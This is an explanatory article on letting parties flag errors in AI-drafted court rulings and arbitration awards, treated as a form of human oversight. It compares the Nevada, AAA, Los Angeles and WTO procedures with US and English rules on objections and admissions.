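# Letting the parties flag errors in AI-drafted decisions: party challenges as a form of oversight

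## AI-drafted decisions and the proposal to let parties check them

Structured party challenge is a procedure that lets the people affected by a draft decision point out specific errors in it, in a set form and by a deadline, before the decision becomes final. Each objection, called a flag, identifies one passage that a party says is wrong, gives the reason and cites the supporting source. The reviewer, who is a human judge, arbitrator or official, decides the flags and is responsible for the decision. The procedure has become relevant to AI because AI systems now write first drafts of rulings, and courts and agencies may have more drafts than their staff can fully check.

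An AI-drafted decision is a court ruling, arbitration award or administrative decision for which an AI system writes the first full draft. The system takes in both sides' filings, identifies the issues, applies the law and writes a reasoned decision, which a human then adopts, edits or discards. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) told trial lawyers in January that the technology could already do this for motions and appeals, and that overburdened courts would probably find it irresistible. Three judges interviewed by Minnesota Lawyer (2026) already work in roughly this way. They use AI to help draft rulings and orders, but they treat the text as a starting point to edit and say they decide the outcome themselves.

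Nobody knows exactly how common AI-drafted decisions are. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom only 112 responded. Of those, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. These figures cover any AI tool, whether or not it wrote a ruling. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 AI uses at federal agencies, 445 of them classed as "high-impact".

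### The cost of checking every draft

In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The referee, a state employee who holds the hearing, must sign off on each ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials said the system could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours by hand, and a spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes. By these figures, the simplest appeals would take at least 15 minutes with AI instead of 10. Long appeals would be faster, but only by relying on the referee to find the draft's mistakes within half an hour when the record takes hours to work through. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*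 reported the same objection in 2024, that the system saves time only "if the review is very cursory".

Nevada's contract required the system's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. The agency's director said his staff had fixed both faults, but that getting accurate rulings was taking far longer than they had expected.

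Reviewers could save time by checking only the risky passages, but they don't know which passages those are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem for lawyers and calls it the "verification-value paradox". A lawyer who has no measurements of where a tool fails on a given task must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience with the tool is of limited help because the underlying models keep changing.

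Heavy caseloads help explain why courts are drawn to AI drafting. In *Beyond chatbots*, Karin Schwartz (2026), a California superior court judge, writes that she has about 890 larger civil cases and 40 smaller ones, with one-third of a research attorney's time to help her. A federal district judge, she writes, may have roughly 350 cases and several law clerks. Software can speed up checking as well as drafting. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026) cites a controlled Stanford study of an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers with the assistant worked about 26% faster and were roughly 6% more accurate. This is a useful gain, but the task was a checklist, and a person still had to go through every file.

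### Scalable oversight

AI researchers have met a more general form of this problem. As models take on harder work, even experts struggle to verify the output. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people with limited time or expertise supervise AI work they could not fully check themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) discusses three families of such methods. In critique, a model writes out the possible flaws in an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. In prover-verifier games, a strong model must produce solutions that a weaker one can check. The key hypothesis behind debate is that in many fields it may be easier to find the flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one.

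Structured party challenge relies on the same hypothesis, but the critics are people with a stake in the case. An employer and a dismissed worker both know things about their dispute that no clerk knows, and each has reason to examine closely the passages that go against them. Each also wants to win, which is different from wanting the draft to be correct.

Recchia and colleagues also caution that most experiments have tested whether a judge reached the right verdict on an answer, and far fewer have tested whether the judge found the actual mistake. This caution applies to courts too, because someone who rejects a bad answer for the wrong reason was lucky and may miss the next one. That is an argument for requiring parties to name the passage and the reason when they flag an error, since a general protest that the decision is unfair gives the reviewer very little to check.

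### Errors of fact, citation and reasoning

In an invented case, a warehouse dismisses a worker for missing shifts, the state denies her unemployment benefits, and she appeals. The draft ruling contains an error of fact if it lists six absences when the employer's attendance log shows two. It contains an error of citation if it relies on an appellate decision that does not exist, or on a real one about theft that has no bearing on absence. It contains an error of reasoning if it correctly states that absence with notice is not misconduct and finds that she always gave notice, but still concludes that she committed misconduct.

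Citation errors are the best-documented kind of error. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (fluent output with no basis in reality). The tracker includes judges' own orders, and 1,264 of the matters date from 2026 alone. Checking whether a cited case exists is the easy part, but *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a review which stops there may miss real cases that do not support the proposition. Human drafts are not free of citation errors either. An automated checker in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found several in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models came into use.

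Errors of reasoning are harder to catch by looking things up. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had several models write a judgment for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. None produced a consistent and logically sound judgment, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. Yet the best texts looked so professional that the jury's first impression was that they were valid. Newer models have since replaced those tested and presumably make such errors less often, but there is no reason to think their remaining errors are easier to spot.

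All the errors in the warehouse example are errors of commission, meaning that the draft contains something wrong. An error of omission is something missing from the draft, such as a controlling precedent or an answer to a party's argument. If the worker had filed a doctor's note and the draft never mentioned it, every sentence could be true and the outcome still wrong. In Nevada's tests, the system referred to the wrong law, an error of commission, and passed over documents, an error of omission. Someone checking a draft line by line can find the wrong law, but only someone who knows about the doctor's note, such as the worker who filed it, can notice that it is missing.

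### The agentic referee

In September, Schwartz (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *The agentic referee*. Her example is a discovery motion. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands documents and answers from the other, and a party files the motion to ask a judge to rule on disputed demands. One motion may contain dozens or hundreds of separate disputes. In the department where Schwartz sat until recently, the first free date for a motion hearing was more than four months away.

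In the first step of the procedure, both sides learn that an AI system will write the proposed ruling and how it will do so, and they consent to the terms. California law already lets litigants send a dispute to a human referee. Schwartz models the procedure on that arrangement but does not claim that it authorises an AI referee.

The system receives the complaint and the papers the judge would ordinarily get: the motion with its exhibits and declarations, the opposition, and the reply. It may take facts only from these documents, and law only from appropriate sources that people can verify. It then works through the requests and the objections to them and produces a proposed ruling with reasons.

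Both parties receive the draft exactly as the system produced it, and either may object to any part. The judge then decides the challenged issues afresh, without deferring to the draft. Lawyers call this de novo review.

The judge saves time on every point that the parties don't contest. A judge who would have faced hundreds of disputes for the first time may receive objections to only a handful, after opposing parties with every incentive to find errors have checked the whole draft. Schwartz suggests that the result might be better vetted as well as faster, though she concedes that much of the benefit disappears if court rules require the judge to verify the entire draft first. She proposes piloting the scheme and gives no figures on how many errors parties would catch. The American Arbitration Association already uses this division of labour, having introduced a process this year in which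 AI drafts an award and a human arbitrator reviews it.

Schwartz also limits the proposal. A human judge would still decide on terminating sanctions, which end a party's case as a penalty, and issue sanctions, which settle a disputed point against a party. The software must be designed and vetted for the task. Most importantly, the proposal assumes that both parties have lawyers and roughly comparable capacity, and Schwartz says it is no substitute for judicial attention where one side represents itself or is materially outmatched. *Return to the cave* (Schwartz, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, gave the underlying reason in its discussion of uncontested matters such as class-action settlements. Where no adverse party can point out an error, that responsibility falls to the judge.

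Nevada's system falls well outside those limits. The agency does not need a claimant's consent, and *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, objects that claimants cannot opt out and might not know that AI wrote the ruling. AI drafts will probably accumulate fastest in benefit appeals, where evenly matched, represented parties are also hardest to find.

### Judges who want no AI drafts

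John Kralik, a retired judge of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, thinks that courts should not use AI to draft decisions. He wrote *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) after learning that his old court was testing a program that drafts tentative rulings. He grants that software may avoid mistakes that tired or impatient people make. His legal objection is that California's constitution and statutes give the duty of hearing and deciding cases to judges, who must be persons.

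Kralik also has practical objections. He worries that a judge who starts from a finished draft may never escape its influence, as do the county's district attorney and a sitting judge who would say so only anonymously. If the program misreads a precedent, the error can spread through an entire trial court, whereas separate judges who read a new question differently help the law develop. Schwartz concedes that a court-wide tool repeats a mistake far more consistently than one judge would. Kralik also asks whom a litigant can hold to account, since appeal courts can correct a judge and a disciplinary commission can bring charges, but neither has power over the programmers. To handle the workload, he proposes adding at least 100 judges and justices.

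Other jurists share his view. In *'The horror! The horror!'* (2026), Gilbert, a retired California appeal justice, fears that judges who rely on AI will lose the ability to decide cases for themselves. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. According to Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), the guidelines let judges use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons. An agentic referee could hardly operate under such rules. But when a federal judge in New Jersey banned AI from his chambers over a flawed opinion, other judges and law professors said that courts had more to gain by embracing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

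Party challenge meets some of these objections better than others. It deals with secrecy, and Kralik himself wants judges to disclose any use of such programs. It partly counters anchoring, because the reviewer sees an argument for why the draft is wrong as well as the draft itself. It is weaker against an error that spreads through a whole court, because each pair of parties sees only its own draft and all of them may miss a plausible misreading.

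The deepest disagreement is over the duty to judge. Schwartz answers that judges already adopt proposed rulings from their research attorneys after independent review, and that her procedure differs mainly in letting the parties see the draft. Kralik would reply that a research attorney is a person the judge trains, supervises and can ignore. The procedures also differ in how much the judge reviews. A judge reviews all of a research attorney's draft, but under the agentic referee the judge exercises independent judgment only on what a party contests. Whether anyone has supervised the rest depends on how well the parties find errors, which can be measured.

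### Five tests of oversight

Suppose an AI system drafts rulings on 100 discovery requests and gets ten wrong. Five of the errors hurt a large company and five hurt its outmatched opponent. The parties flag nine rulings, and six of those flags are right. The company has found all five errors that hurt it, and the opponent has found one of its five. The other three flags are mistaken.

The catch rate is the share of the draft's real errors that some party flags, here six out of ten. It has to be high, or most of the errors will go uncorrected. False flags have to be few, because each one takes the reviewer's time. If the parties flagged all 100 rulings, the catch rate would be perfect, but the reviewer would have to check every ruling.

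The reviewer must also rule correctly on what the parties flag. If the reviewer rejects the three mistaken flags, upholds five of the correct ones and wrongly dismisses a correct one from the company, five of the original ten errors remain.

Four of those five are among the 91 rulings that nobody flagged, an error rate of about 4%. A real court would not know this rate, because it cannot tell a ruling that both sides accept as correct from one whose error both sides overlooked. To estimate the rate, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged rulings independently. Without that check, the court can only guess at the catch rate too, since calculating it requires knowing how many errors both sides missed.

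The last test is whether strong and weak parties get similar protection. The draft had ten errors, and five hurt each side. After the challenge, five errors remained, and four of them hurt the weaker side.

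## What the parties are shown before the decision is final

Parties can flag errors only in text they see. If a draft contains ten errors and the parties receive only the pages with four of them, they can catch at most 40% of the errors. The agentic referee would give both sides the system's full, unedited draft. The AI drafting schemes that arbitrators and courts have started to use show the parties less.

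### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution in the United States, launched its AI Arbitrator in 2025. In July 2026, the system still handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained*. Both sides must opt in. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they consent to a preliminary decision by the system, subject to a human arbitrator's review.

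The claimant files its arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Neither the system nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, each party then checks the system's summaries of its own claims, exhibits and legal authorities and corrects any mistakes. The system next summarises the whole case, including both sides' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this summary too, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

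The parties see neither the system's analyses of the key issues nor the draft award. In the remaining steps, the system analyses each key issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback on the analyses. It then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The AAA says in answer to a direct question that the parties are not shown the analyses or the draft. In its outline on the same page, it also writes that the parties validate a "structured case narrative and analysis", which might suggest that they see the system's reasoning.

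Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra work. The contract requires written notice within ten days, and the subcontractor emailed its notice on the eighth day. If the system's summary omits the email or dates it to the eighteenth, the subcontractor will probably notice, because the claim depends on it. It will also notice if the list of key issues leaves out its argument that the contractor had agreed to the work anyway. So the AAA's procedure can expose some errors of omission, such as the warehouse worker's missing doctor's note.

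Parties who see only the summaries cannot flag errors that first appear in the draft award, however accurate the summaries are. For example, the draft might reject the claim on the ground that an email is not written notice, citing an appellate decision that does not exist. It might also misread a real decision, draw a conclusion that does not follow from the findings, or get a date wrong that was correct in the summary. The parties can check the authorities they supplied themselves, but not how the system applied them or what other law it used.

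Only the human arbitrator can catch those errors before the award is final. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies". The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. An arbitrator who has already worked through the issue analyses knows the case better than someone who first sees it in a finished draft, but may also be slower to notice errors in reasoning they helped to shape.

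The parties first read the reasoning when the award is issued, and by then they can do almost nothing about it. They have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The subcontractor could get a wrong total fixed, but to challenge the invented case it would have to go to court, where it would probably lose. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that federal law lets courts set aside an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough.

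The AAA reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less than under its ordinary procedure, and its product page lists a cost saving of 35–45%. These are the AAA's own figures, and it does not say how many cases they are based on. It also told Bloomberg that the system could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, whereas a 20–25% reduction would cut it only to about 45–60 days. *International Arbitration*, a briefing by the law firm Akin, describes the 30–45 day figure as a projection.

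Most of that time is already allotted to the parties. The respondent has ten business days to answer the initial filing, each of the three main submissions may take another ten, and the arbitrator has five for the award. If everyone uses the full time, the case lasts nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage. Giving the parties five more business days to flag errors in the draft award would add one week, plus whatever time the arbitrator needed to rule on the flags. That is a modest delay for a check on the reasoning, provided the losing side does not use it to reargue the case.

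### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

In California's trial courts, litigants often see a judge's full reasoning before a ruling becomes final, but they may not know whether AI wrote any of it. In February 2026, two of the state's largest courts began testing a tool from Learned Hand, a company that sells AI only to the judiciary. A judge or research attorney uploads the case papers, and the tool organises the record, researches the law and produces drafts. When it announced the Los Angeles pilot jointly with the court, Learned Hand said the tool links its output to the source material in the case file and runs several rounds of verification.

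The Los Angeles pilot gives about six civil judges access to an AI drafting tool until early 2027. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, a provisional decision on a motion that the court releases before the hearing. The parties would therefore see a draft that a judge had already edited and was prepared to put forward, unlike the agentic referee's raw draft.

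Public accounts conflict on how far judges have used the tool for drafting. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told Mihalovich and Johnson, in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, that the judges and their research attorneys were mainly using it for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that the tool was a research aide, but also said she used AI to help draft rulings. But Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, wrote in April of a tool that "might, someday" help with first drafts (*No 'Horror' here*, 2026). In June, he flatly denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026).

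The court's spokesperson says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases, which may explain most of the disagreement. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and both courts refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether plaintiffs knew of any testing on their cases. If the spokesperson is right, no litigant has yet had a chance to flag an error in a draft from the pilot.

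Old motions are a sensible place to start testing. The court already has the filings and the human-written ruling for each one, so it could count the errors in each AI draft and see which ones the judge caught while editing. It could also send some drafts to the original lawyers and record which errors they found. The court has said it will evaluate the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, but officials would not describe their criteria in detail. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published results as of May. The court's position did not appear to have changed by September, when Riff (2026), in *Los Angeles Superior Court*, replied to Kralik's call to keep AI out of drafting. Riff agreed that human judges would always make the decisions, while the court went on evaluating the tool.

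The court expects to use the tool on summary judgment motions, where one side asks to win without a trial and the other has a strong reason to challenge a bad draft. But it also intends to use the tool on motions to approve class-action settlements, the kind of uncontested matter that Schwartz would leave to the judge.

Riverside's test is smaller, with a $10,000 agreement and access for seven attorneys who work on civil and probate matters. They mainly use the tool to write research memos that help judges reach decisions, and the court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, says the tool does not draft tentative rulings. The parties do not normally see these memos. If a memo misdescribes a precedent and the judge relies on it, the parties can challenge the result, but they cannot tell that the mistake began with an AI system. When Learned Hand's founder asked which motions caused the most pain,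 a Riverside executive named discovery motions among the most laborious. Schwartz chose the same kind of motion for the agentic referee.

### Contesting a tentative ruling

California already has a routine way for parties to contest a draft, or "tentative," ruling, whoever wrote it. Rule 3.1308 of the California Rules of Court lets courts choose between two procedures. In the first, the court releases the tentative ruling by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing, and a party that wants to argue must notify the court and the other side by 4 p.m. that day. If no party does so and the judge has not asked for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the court's ruling. In the second, the court sets its own release time, the parties need not give notice, and the ruling does not become final until the hearing. Judges need not issue a tentative ruling.

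This procedure shows the parties much more than the AAA's does. The subcontractor's lawyer could look up the invented case, find nothing, and tell the judge at the hearing the next day. But under the first version, a lawyer may have only an hour to decide whether to contest the ruling and one evening to prepare. That may be enough for a two-page ruling on a single question, but hardly for one that decides 200 discovery requests. The lawyer also makes the challenge orally, and the rule does not require anyone to identify a specific passage or the judge to explain which objections led to changes.

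AI drafting could let courts give the parties more time to review a tentative ruling before the hearing. Riff told Kabateck and Karnikian (2026, *Not if, but when*) that the shortage of research attorneys' time drives the delay between filing a motion and getting it heard. If the tool relieves that shortage, a court could release a long tentative ruling a week before the hearing instead of the previous afternoon, and still hear the motion sooner than it does now.

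### What California requires judges to disclose

California does not require a judge to disclose that AI helped write a tentative ruling. Rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), took effect in September 2025 and requires any court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. If the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", the policy must require the court to disclose this, identify the system, and describe how the court used it.

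An AI-drafted tentative ruling falls outside this requirement. The rule covers all AI use by court staff, but it covers judges only outside their adjudicative role, and deciding a motion is central to that role. For adjudicative work, a separate provision, standard 10.80, only tells judges to consider disclosure. Even if a court's own policy extended the rule's test to rulings, a draft that a judge had edited would not consist entirely of AI output. Los Angeles requires its judges to edit every draft, so a ruling there would never meet the test if the judge followed the court's instructions.

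Six of the 19 commenters on the proposal asked for a complete ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders, according to the task force's report accompanying the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). The task force, which wrote the proposal, declined, partly because a broadly worded ban would also cover legal research tools and grammar checkers. It added that the existing code of judicial ethics probably already forbids judges to have AI decide issues or write their opinions for them, and it left the details to the judicial ethics committees. On that view, much depends on how seriously the judge reviews and edits a draft, which the parties cannot observe.

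Disclosing that AI drafted a tentative ruling affects what the parties check, even though they can contest the ruling without knowing who or what wrote it. A lawyer who believes a judge and a research attorney wrote it has little reason to check whether every cited case exists, and with one evening to prepare would sensibly spend it on the argument. Someone who knew that AI wrote the first draft might start with the citations and quotations. According to Riff, the tool already links every citation to its source for the judge. If the court released those links with the tentative ruling, the parties could make the same checks in minutes.

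### Procedures that show the parties a full draft

Parties were commenting on full draft decisions long before AI could write them. In World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes between governments, under Article 15 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the panel that hears the case first sends the parties the descriptive part of its report, covering the facts and arguments, for comment. The AAA's procedure stops at roughly this point. The WTO panel then issues an interim report that includes its findings and conclusions, and either government may ask it to review "precise aspects" before the report becomes final. If neither comments, the interim report becomes the final one. The suggested timetable allows two weeks for comments on the descriptive part and one week for requests to review the interim report.

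Panels can give the parties longer to respond. *Interim Review* (2014) describes a case between Mexico and the United States in which the panel sent out its interim report on 5 May 2011. Both governments submitted requests for review on 26 May, and each commented on the other's requests on 14 June. These comments are useful because a flag that looks convincing on its own may look different after the other side has answered it.

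The final report must also discuss the arguments the parties made at this stage, which leaves a public record of what they asked for and what the panel did. *The Evolving Role of Precedent in WTO Dispute Settlement* reproduces two examples from a dispute over US anti-dumping duties on Canadian lumber. The United States objected to a sentence calling a point "well established" in WTO case law, because it might suggest that earlier rulings, rather than the treaties, create governments' obligations. The panel changed the wording and said that the change did not affect its meaning. The United States also asked the panel to remove a reference to "cogent reasons", the test the panel had used to justify departing from an earlier ruling, but the panel refused. Two examples cannot show how often interim review corrects real errors. However, because panels answer requests paragraph by paragraph, a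 researcher could count the changes across many reports and separate new wording from new findings.

Some US trade and investment treaties give the parties much more time when a foreign investor brings a claim against a government before an arbitration tribunal. Under Article 10.20 of the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, either side may require the tribunal to circulate its proposed award on liability. The investor and the government then have 60 days to comment in writing on any aspect of it. The tribunal must consider the comments and issue its award within another 45 days. The other governments in the treaty also receive the draft but may not comment. The requirement lapses if an appeal becomes available, which suggests that the negotiators saw comments on the draft as a partial substitute for an appeal.

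Under a practice direction to the English Civil Procedure Rules, a judge who has taken time to write a judgment normally sends the draft to the parties' lawyers by 4 p.m. on the second working day before releasing it. The lawyers may show it to their clients in confidence, but nobody may publish it or act on it yet. The lawyers then send the judge proposed corrections, with copies to the other side.

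| Procedure | What the parties see | Usual time to respond | What they may raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA AI Arbitrator | Summaries, key issues and timeline, but not the analysis or draft award | The rules state no fixed period | Errors and gaps in the summaries |
| California tentative ruling | The judge's provisional ruling | From an hour to give notice; argument the next day | Any point, in oral argument |
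| WTO interim review | Descriptive part, then the full report with findings | Two weeks, then one week; panels may allow more | "Precise aspects", without new evidence |
| Central American trade agreement | The full proposed award on liability | 60 days | Any aspect |
| English draft judgment | The full judgment, in confidence | About two working days | Slips, factual errors and unclear wording |

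### Corrections or a second argument

A common complaint about these procedures is that the losing side uses them to reargue the case. In the 2011 case, Mexico objected that many of the US comments were attempts to change the panel's substantive findings or to "enter into debate with the Panel". Canada made the same objection to both US requests in the lumber dispute, including one for a harmless change of wording. English judges have been blunter. In *R (Edwards) v Environment Agency*, decided by the House of Lords in 2008, Lord Hoffmann reminded counsel that they received drafts to help correct misprints, inadvertent factual errors and ambiguities, not to reargue the appeal.

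The complaint about reargument is fair when a party repeats points that the decision-maker has considered and rejected. It is harder to apply to errors of reasoning. If a draft finds that the warehouse worker always gave notice and still concludes that she committed misconduct, she cannot flag the mistake without asking for a different outcome. Her employer will say she is rearguing the case, and in a sense she is. A strict ban on reargument would limit the parties to flagging errors of fact and citation, and the reviewer would have to find faulty reasoning without their help.

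The panel in Mexico's case used a better rule. It let parties ask it to reconsider specific factual or legal findings, as long as the request did not rely on new evidence, and it declined to dismiss requests merely because they sought a different result. A reviewer can apply this rule quickly because it is usually easy to see whether a document was already in the record. The rule does not stop a party from repeating itself at length, but a page limit could.

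The English restriction also makes more sense for a judgment that a human has written. By the time counsel see the draft, the judge has heard the arguments, thought them through and set out reasons, and a party who still disagrees may be able to appeal. No human has yet considered the arguments in an unreviewed AI draft, so a party who attacks its reasoning is asking the judge to consider the question for the first time.

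## How a challenge is written: specific objections, admissions and denials

Courts have long needed litigants to say exactly what they dispute, and they have several ways of making them do so. Usually one side writes numbered statements and the other has to answer each one. When an AI system has drafted the ruling, the statements can come from the draft, and both sides can answer them.

### Requests for admission

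Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions*, 2025) lets either side in a US federal lawsuit send the other a request for admission, a written statement that the other side must admit or deny, normally within 30 days. Audet and Fanady's *Requests for admission*, a chapter for practising litigators, gives the sample "Admit that you owned the automobile on the day of the accident."

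Each request must state only one matter. If a request covered both owning the car and speeding, a defendant who had kept to the speed limit could deny it without revealing whether they owned the car.

A request for admission may concern a fact, the application of law to a fact, an opinion about either, or whether a document is genuine. Before 1970, most courts upheld objections to requests that mixed law and fact. The committee that revised the rule that year allowed them because such an admission may narrow a case more than an admission of a bare fact would, according to its notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2002). For example, if an employer admits that its driver was acting within the scope of his employment when he crashed, that may remove a major issue from the trial. Requests about law unconnected to the facts of the case are still not allowed.

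The party who receives a request must admit it, specifically deny it, or explain in detail why it can truthfully do neither. A denial must address the substance of the statement. If only part of the statement is true, the party must admit that part and deny or qualify the rest. A party may answer that it doesn't know only if it has made a reasonable inquiry and still lacks the information. Some courts used to let parties answer from what they already knew. The 1970 committee rejected that practice, partly because a party would usually need to investigate the matter for its own case anyway.

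A party may not refuse to answer merely because the matter is in dispute, since it can deny the matter. If an answer is defective, the other side can ask the judge to order a better one or to treat the matter as admitted. The matter also counts as admitted if the party does not answer in time. Before 1970, some courts treated a defective answer as an automatic admission, so a party could discover at trial that it had admitted something it thought it had denied. A reviewer of AI drafts could cause the same unfair surprise by discarding a badly written flag without comment. It would be better to tell the party what the flag lacks while there is still time to add it.

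Requests for admission also force the party that benefits from an error to take a position on it. Suppose a draft misdates the subcontractor's email, making its notice look late. The contractor has no reason to flag that. But if the subcontractor flags the date in a request for admission, the contractor must look at the email and admit or deny the correction.

According to Audet and Fanady, courts have held that a Rule 36 request may not ask a party to admit a summary or interpretation of a document, or the accuracy of a quotation from it. This restriction would not suit AI drafts, which consist largely of summaries and quotations. A challenge form that excluded them would miss some of the errors that are easiest to prove.

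### Paying for an unreasonable denial

A party could still deny everything and make its opponent prove it. Rule 37(c)(2) makes this expensive. If the opponent later proves the matter, it can ask the court to make the denying party pay the reasonable cost of proving it, including lawyers' fees. The court must agree unless one of four exceptions applies:

- the court had held the request objectionable;
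- the admission was of no substantial importance;
- the party had a reasonable ground to believe that it might win on the point;
- the party had some other good reason not to admit it.

Audet and Fanady cite cases in which courts did and didn't penalise a refusal to admit. In *SEC v. Happ*, a court penalised the US securities regulator for refusing without justification to admit that telephone billing records were authentic and that nobody had made a call at a particular time. In *U.S. v. Pecore*, the court refused to award expenses because the facts behind the requests were confusing enough to make the party's position reasonable. The Ninth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, upheld another refusal to award expenses where both sides had potentially valid arguments. It also said that courts judge the importance of a request as of the date a party makes it, so a party doesn't become liable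 for expenses if a point that looked minor at the time later proves important.

Rule 37 would work well against a party that denied the date on an email in its own files. It would do little about disputes over reasoning, where both sides can usually find a respectable argument. It also compensates the opposing party, who can prove an email's date at almost no cost, but doesn't cover the reviewer's time, which is the scarce resource in party challenge. A court that wanted to discourage pointless denials of flags would probably need to charge for them separately.

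### Objections to a magistrate judge's report

Federal courts already have a procedure much like the agentic referee, except that a human writes the draft. A magistrate judge, who assists the district judges, writes a report and recommendation, and the parties may object before a district judge decides. The district judge must review de novo any part of the report to which a party properly objects, so the standard for a proper objection determines which parts get that review.

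Larone Elijah, a federal prisoner without a lawyer, argued that the Bureau of Prisons had miscalculated his release date. One of his three claims would have moved the date forward by 63 days. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing his petition, and Elijah objected in three numbered claims, citing new case law. The district judge decided he was only trying to "reargue his case" and called the objection nonspecific. The judge therefore reviewed the recommendation only for clear error and dismissed the petition.

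In *Elijah v. Dunbar*, Chief Judge Gregory (2023) wrote that an objection must be specific enough to alert the judge to its true ground. A party who writes only "I object" preserves nothing, but a party may repeat an earlier argument if the objection is specific. Gregory reasoned that district judges don't have to consider new arguments at this stage, so if they could also disregard old ones, a party might have nothing left to say. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back, and even the prison warden conceded that the district judge had been wrong.

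A flag may repeat an argument from the party's filings only if it shows which part of the draft the argument contradicts. This requirement is a good answer to the complaint that parties use drafts to reargue their case.

Vague objections tend to fail. The Sixth Circuit held in *Wurth v. Brown* (1992) that a general objection to a whole report has the same effect as no objection. In a case before the Tenth Circuit (2000), the district court had treated an objection as merely general when the party concluded that the report "should be overruled in its entirety".

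A specificity rule also gives a busy judge an easy way to avoid work. The Fourth Circuit said in 2017 that objections may repeat earlier arguments, yet Gregory lists seven district court decisions from the next five years that still relied on an older ruling against objections that "rehash" them. The Fourth Circuit had to repeat the point in *Clinton Johnson, Jr. v. B. Dancelon* (2025). If reviewers of AI drafts can dismiss flags as too vague, someone should check how often they do so and whether the flags were in fact vague. A set form would prevent some of these disputes, because a party who has filled in the passage, the correction and the source has already been specific.

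### Numbered facts and Scott schedules

A party asking a US federal court for summary judgment has to show that no important fact is in genuine dispute. Many district courts require it to file a numbered statement of the facts it considers undisputed, with a citation to the evidence for each. The opponent answers under the same numbers. Local Rule 56.1 of the federal district court in Chicago normally limits the statement to 80 paragraphs. An opponent who disputes a paragraph must cite specific evidence and briefly explain how it contradicts the stated fact. The requirement to explain is worth copying in a challenge form, because a bare reference to a 40-page exhibit leaves the reviewer to find the relevant line and guess why it matters.

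English construction courts use a table called a Scott schedule. Decisis' *Scott Schedules* traces it to George Alexander Scott, who in 1920 became an Official Referee, a judge in the forerunner of the Technology and Construction Court. Defendants then, as now, tended to begin with a blanket denial, and the parties arrived at trial without a list of what they disagreed about. Scott's table gives each alleged defect its own row, with the claimant's complaint and cost estimate, the defendant's reply and cost estimate, and an empty column for the judge.

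The Ministry of Justice's *Scott Schedule Note* illustrates the table with a badly built bathroom. In one row, the claimant says that the builder damaged tiles around the foot of the basin and that retiling the room will cost £1,000. The builder admits cracking a few tiles, but says that they are out of sight and that he could replace them for £100. Because of that admission, the judge only has to decide how much of the room needs new tiles.

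Under the note, a defendant who denies all liability is also expected to give a figure for the repair. Otherwise, a judge who upholds the complaint has only the claimant's figure. The same should apply to a party that opposes a flag. The contractor might maintain that the draft is correct, but it should also say how the passage should read if the reviewer disagrees.

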